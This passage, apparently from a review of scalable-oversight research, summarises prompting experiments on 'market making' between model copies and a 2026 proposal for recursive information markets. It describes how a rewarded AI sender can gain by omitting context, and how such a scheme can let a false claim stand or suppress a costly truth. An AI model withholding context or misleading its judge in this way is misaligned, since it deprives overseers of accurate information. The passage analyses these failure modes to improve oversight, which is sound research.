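Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version by prompting. One copy of a model answers a question and gives a probability. Another copy makes an argument meant to change that probability as much as possible, and the first copy answers again, up to ten times. Across five sets of factual and ethical questions, the final answers of the Qwen models were on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their first answers. The changes were smaller for the other model families, ranging from −1.0 to +2.7 points for OpenAI's models and from −0.9 to +5.0 points for Llama models. Mid-sized models tended to gain most.

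These results provide little evidence about the incentives that market making is supposed to create. Nobody trained the adversary, so it had no chance to learn which tricks work, and Gho and colleagues say they assumed good faith. The forecaster also didn't have to predict a person's final belief. The first copy gave its own opinion instead, and some of the improvement may have come from answering several times. The stopping rule is also loose. It treats the process as settled when the last three probabilities are within 0.2 of one another, so a model that goes from 0.45 to 0.55 to 0.60 counts as stable even though it has just changed its answer.

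#### Paying for what turned out to help

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from yes/no forecasts to decisions in general. It begins with the problem that a sender can gain by leaving out context whenever the reward is given as soon as the listener has read the message. Suppose a listener gives an event a probability of 0.1. A fact raises this to 0.4, but further context lowers it to 0.2. By the listener's own estimate, the fact alone improves their expected logarithmic score by 0.31, while the fact with its context improves it by only 0.04. A sender who knows both and is rewarded for this improvement will leave out the context.

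Their solution is to let copies of the model add information in turn and to calculate the rewards only at the end. Once the listener has seen everything, it estimates how much each addition improved the decision. In this example, the listener's final belief is 0.2. By that standard, moving the listener from 0.1 to 0.4 was a mistake and earns −0.05, while the copy that supplied the context earns +0.09. The first sender would have earned +0.04 by giving both pieces together, so it now does better by including the context.

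In theory, the first sender gives the most useful-looking information that no later sender can profitably overturn. As in Hubinger's version, the listener's final belief is used in place of the truth, so a false claim still counts as helpful if nobody overturns it.

The scheme can also fail when the truth would convince the listener. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a choice between two options in which the second is better. One cheap piece of information shows this, another seems to refute it, and the evidence that answers the refutation costs 100 to produce. The first sender expects the refutation and knows nobody will pay to answer it, so it never mentions that the second option is better.
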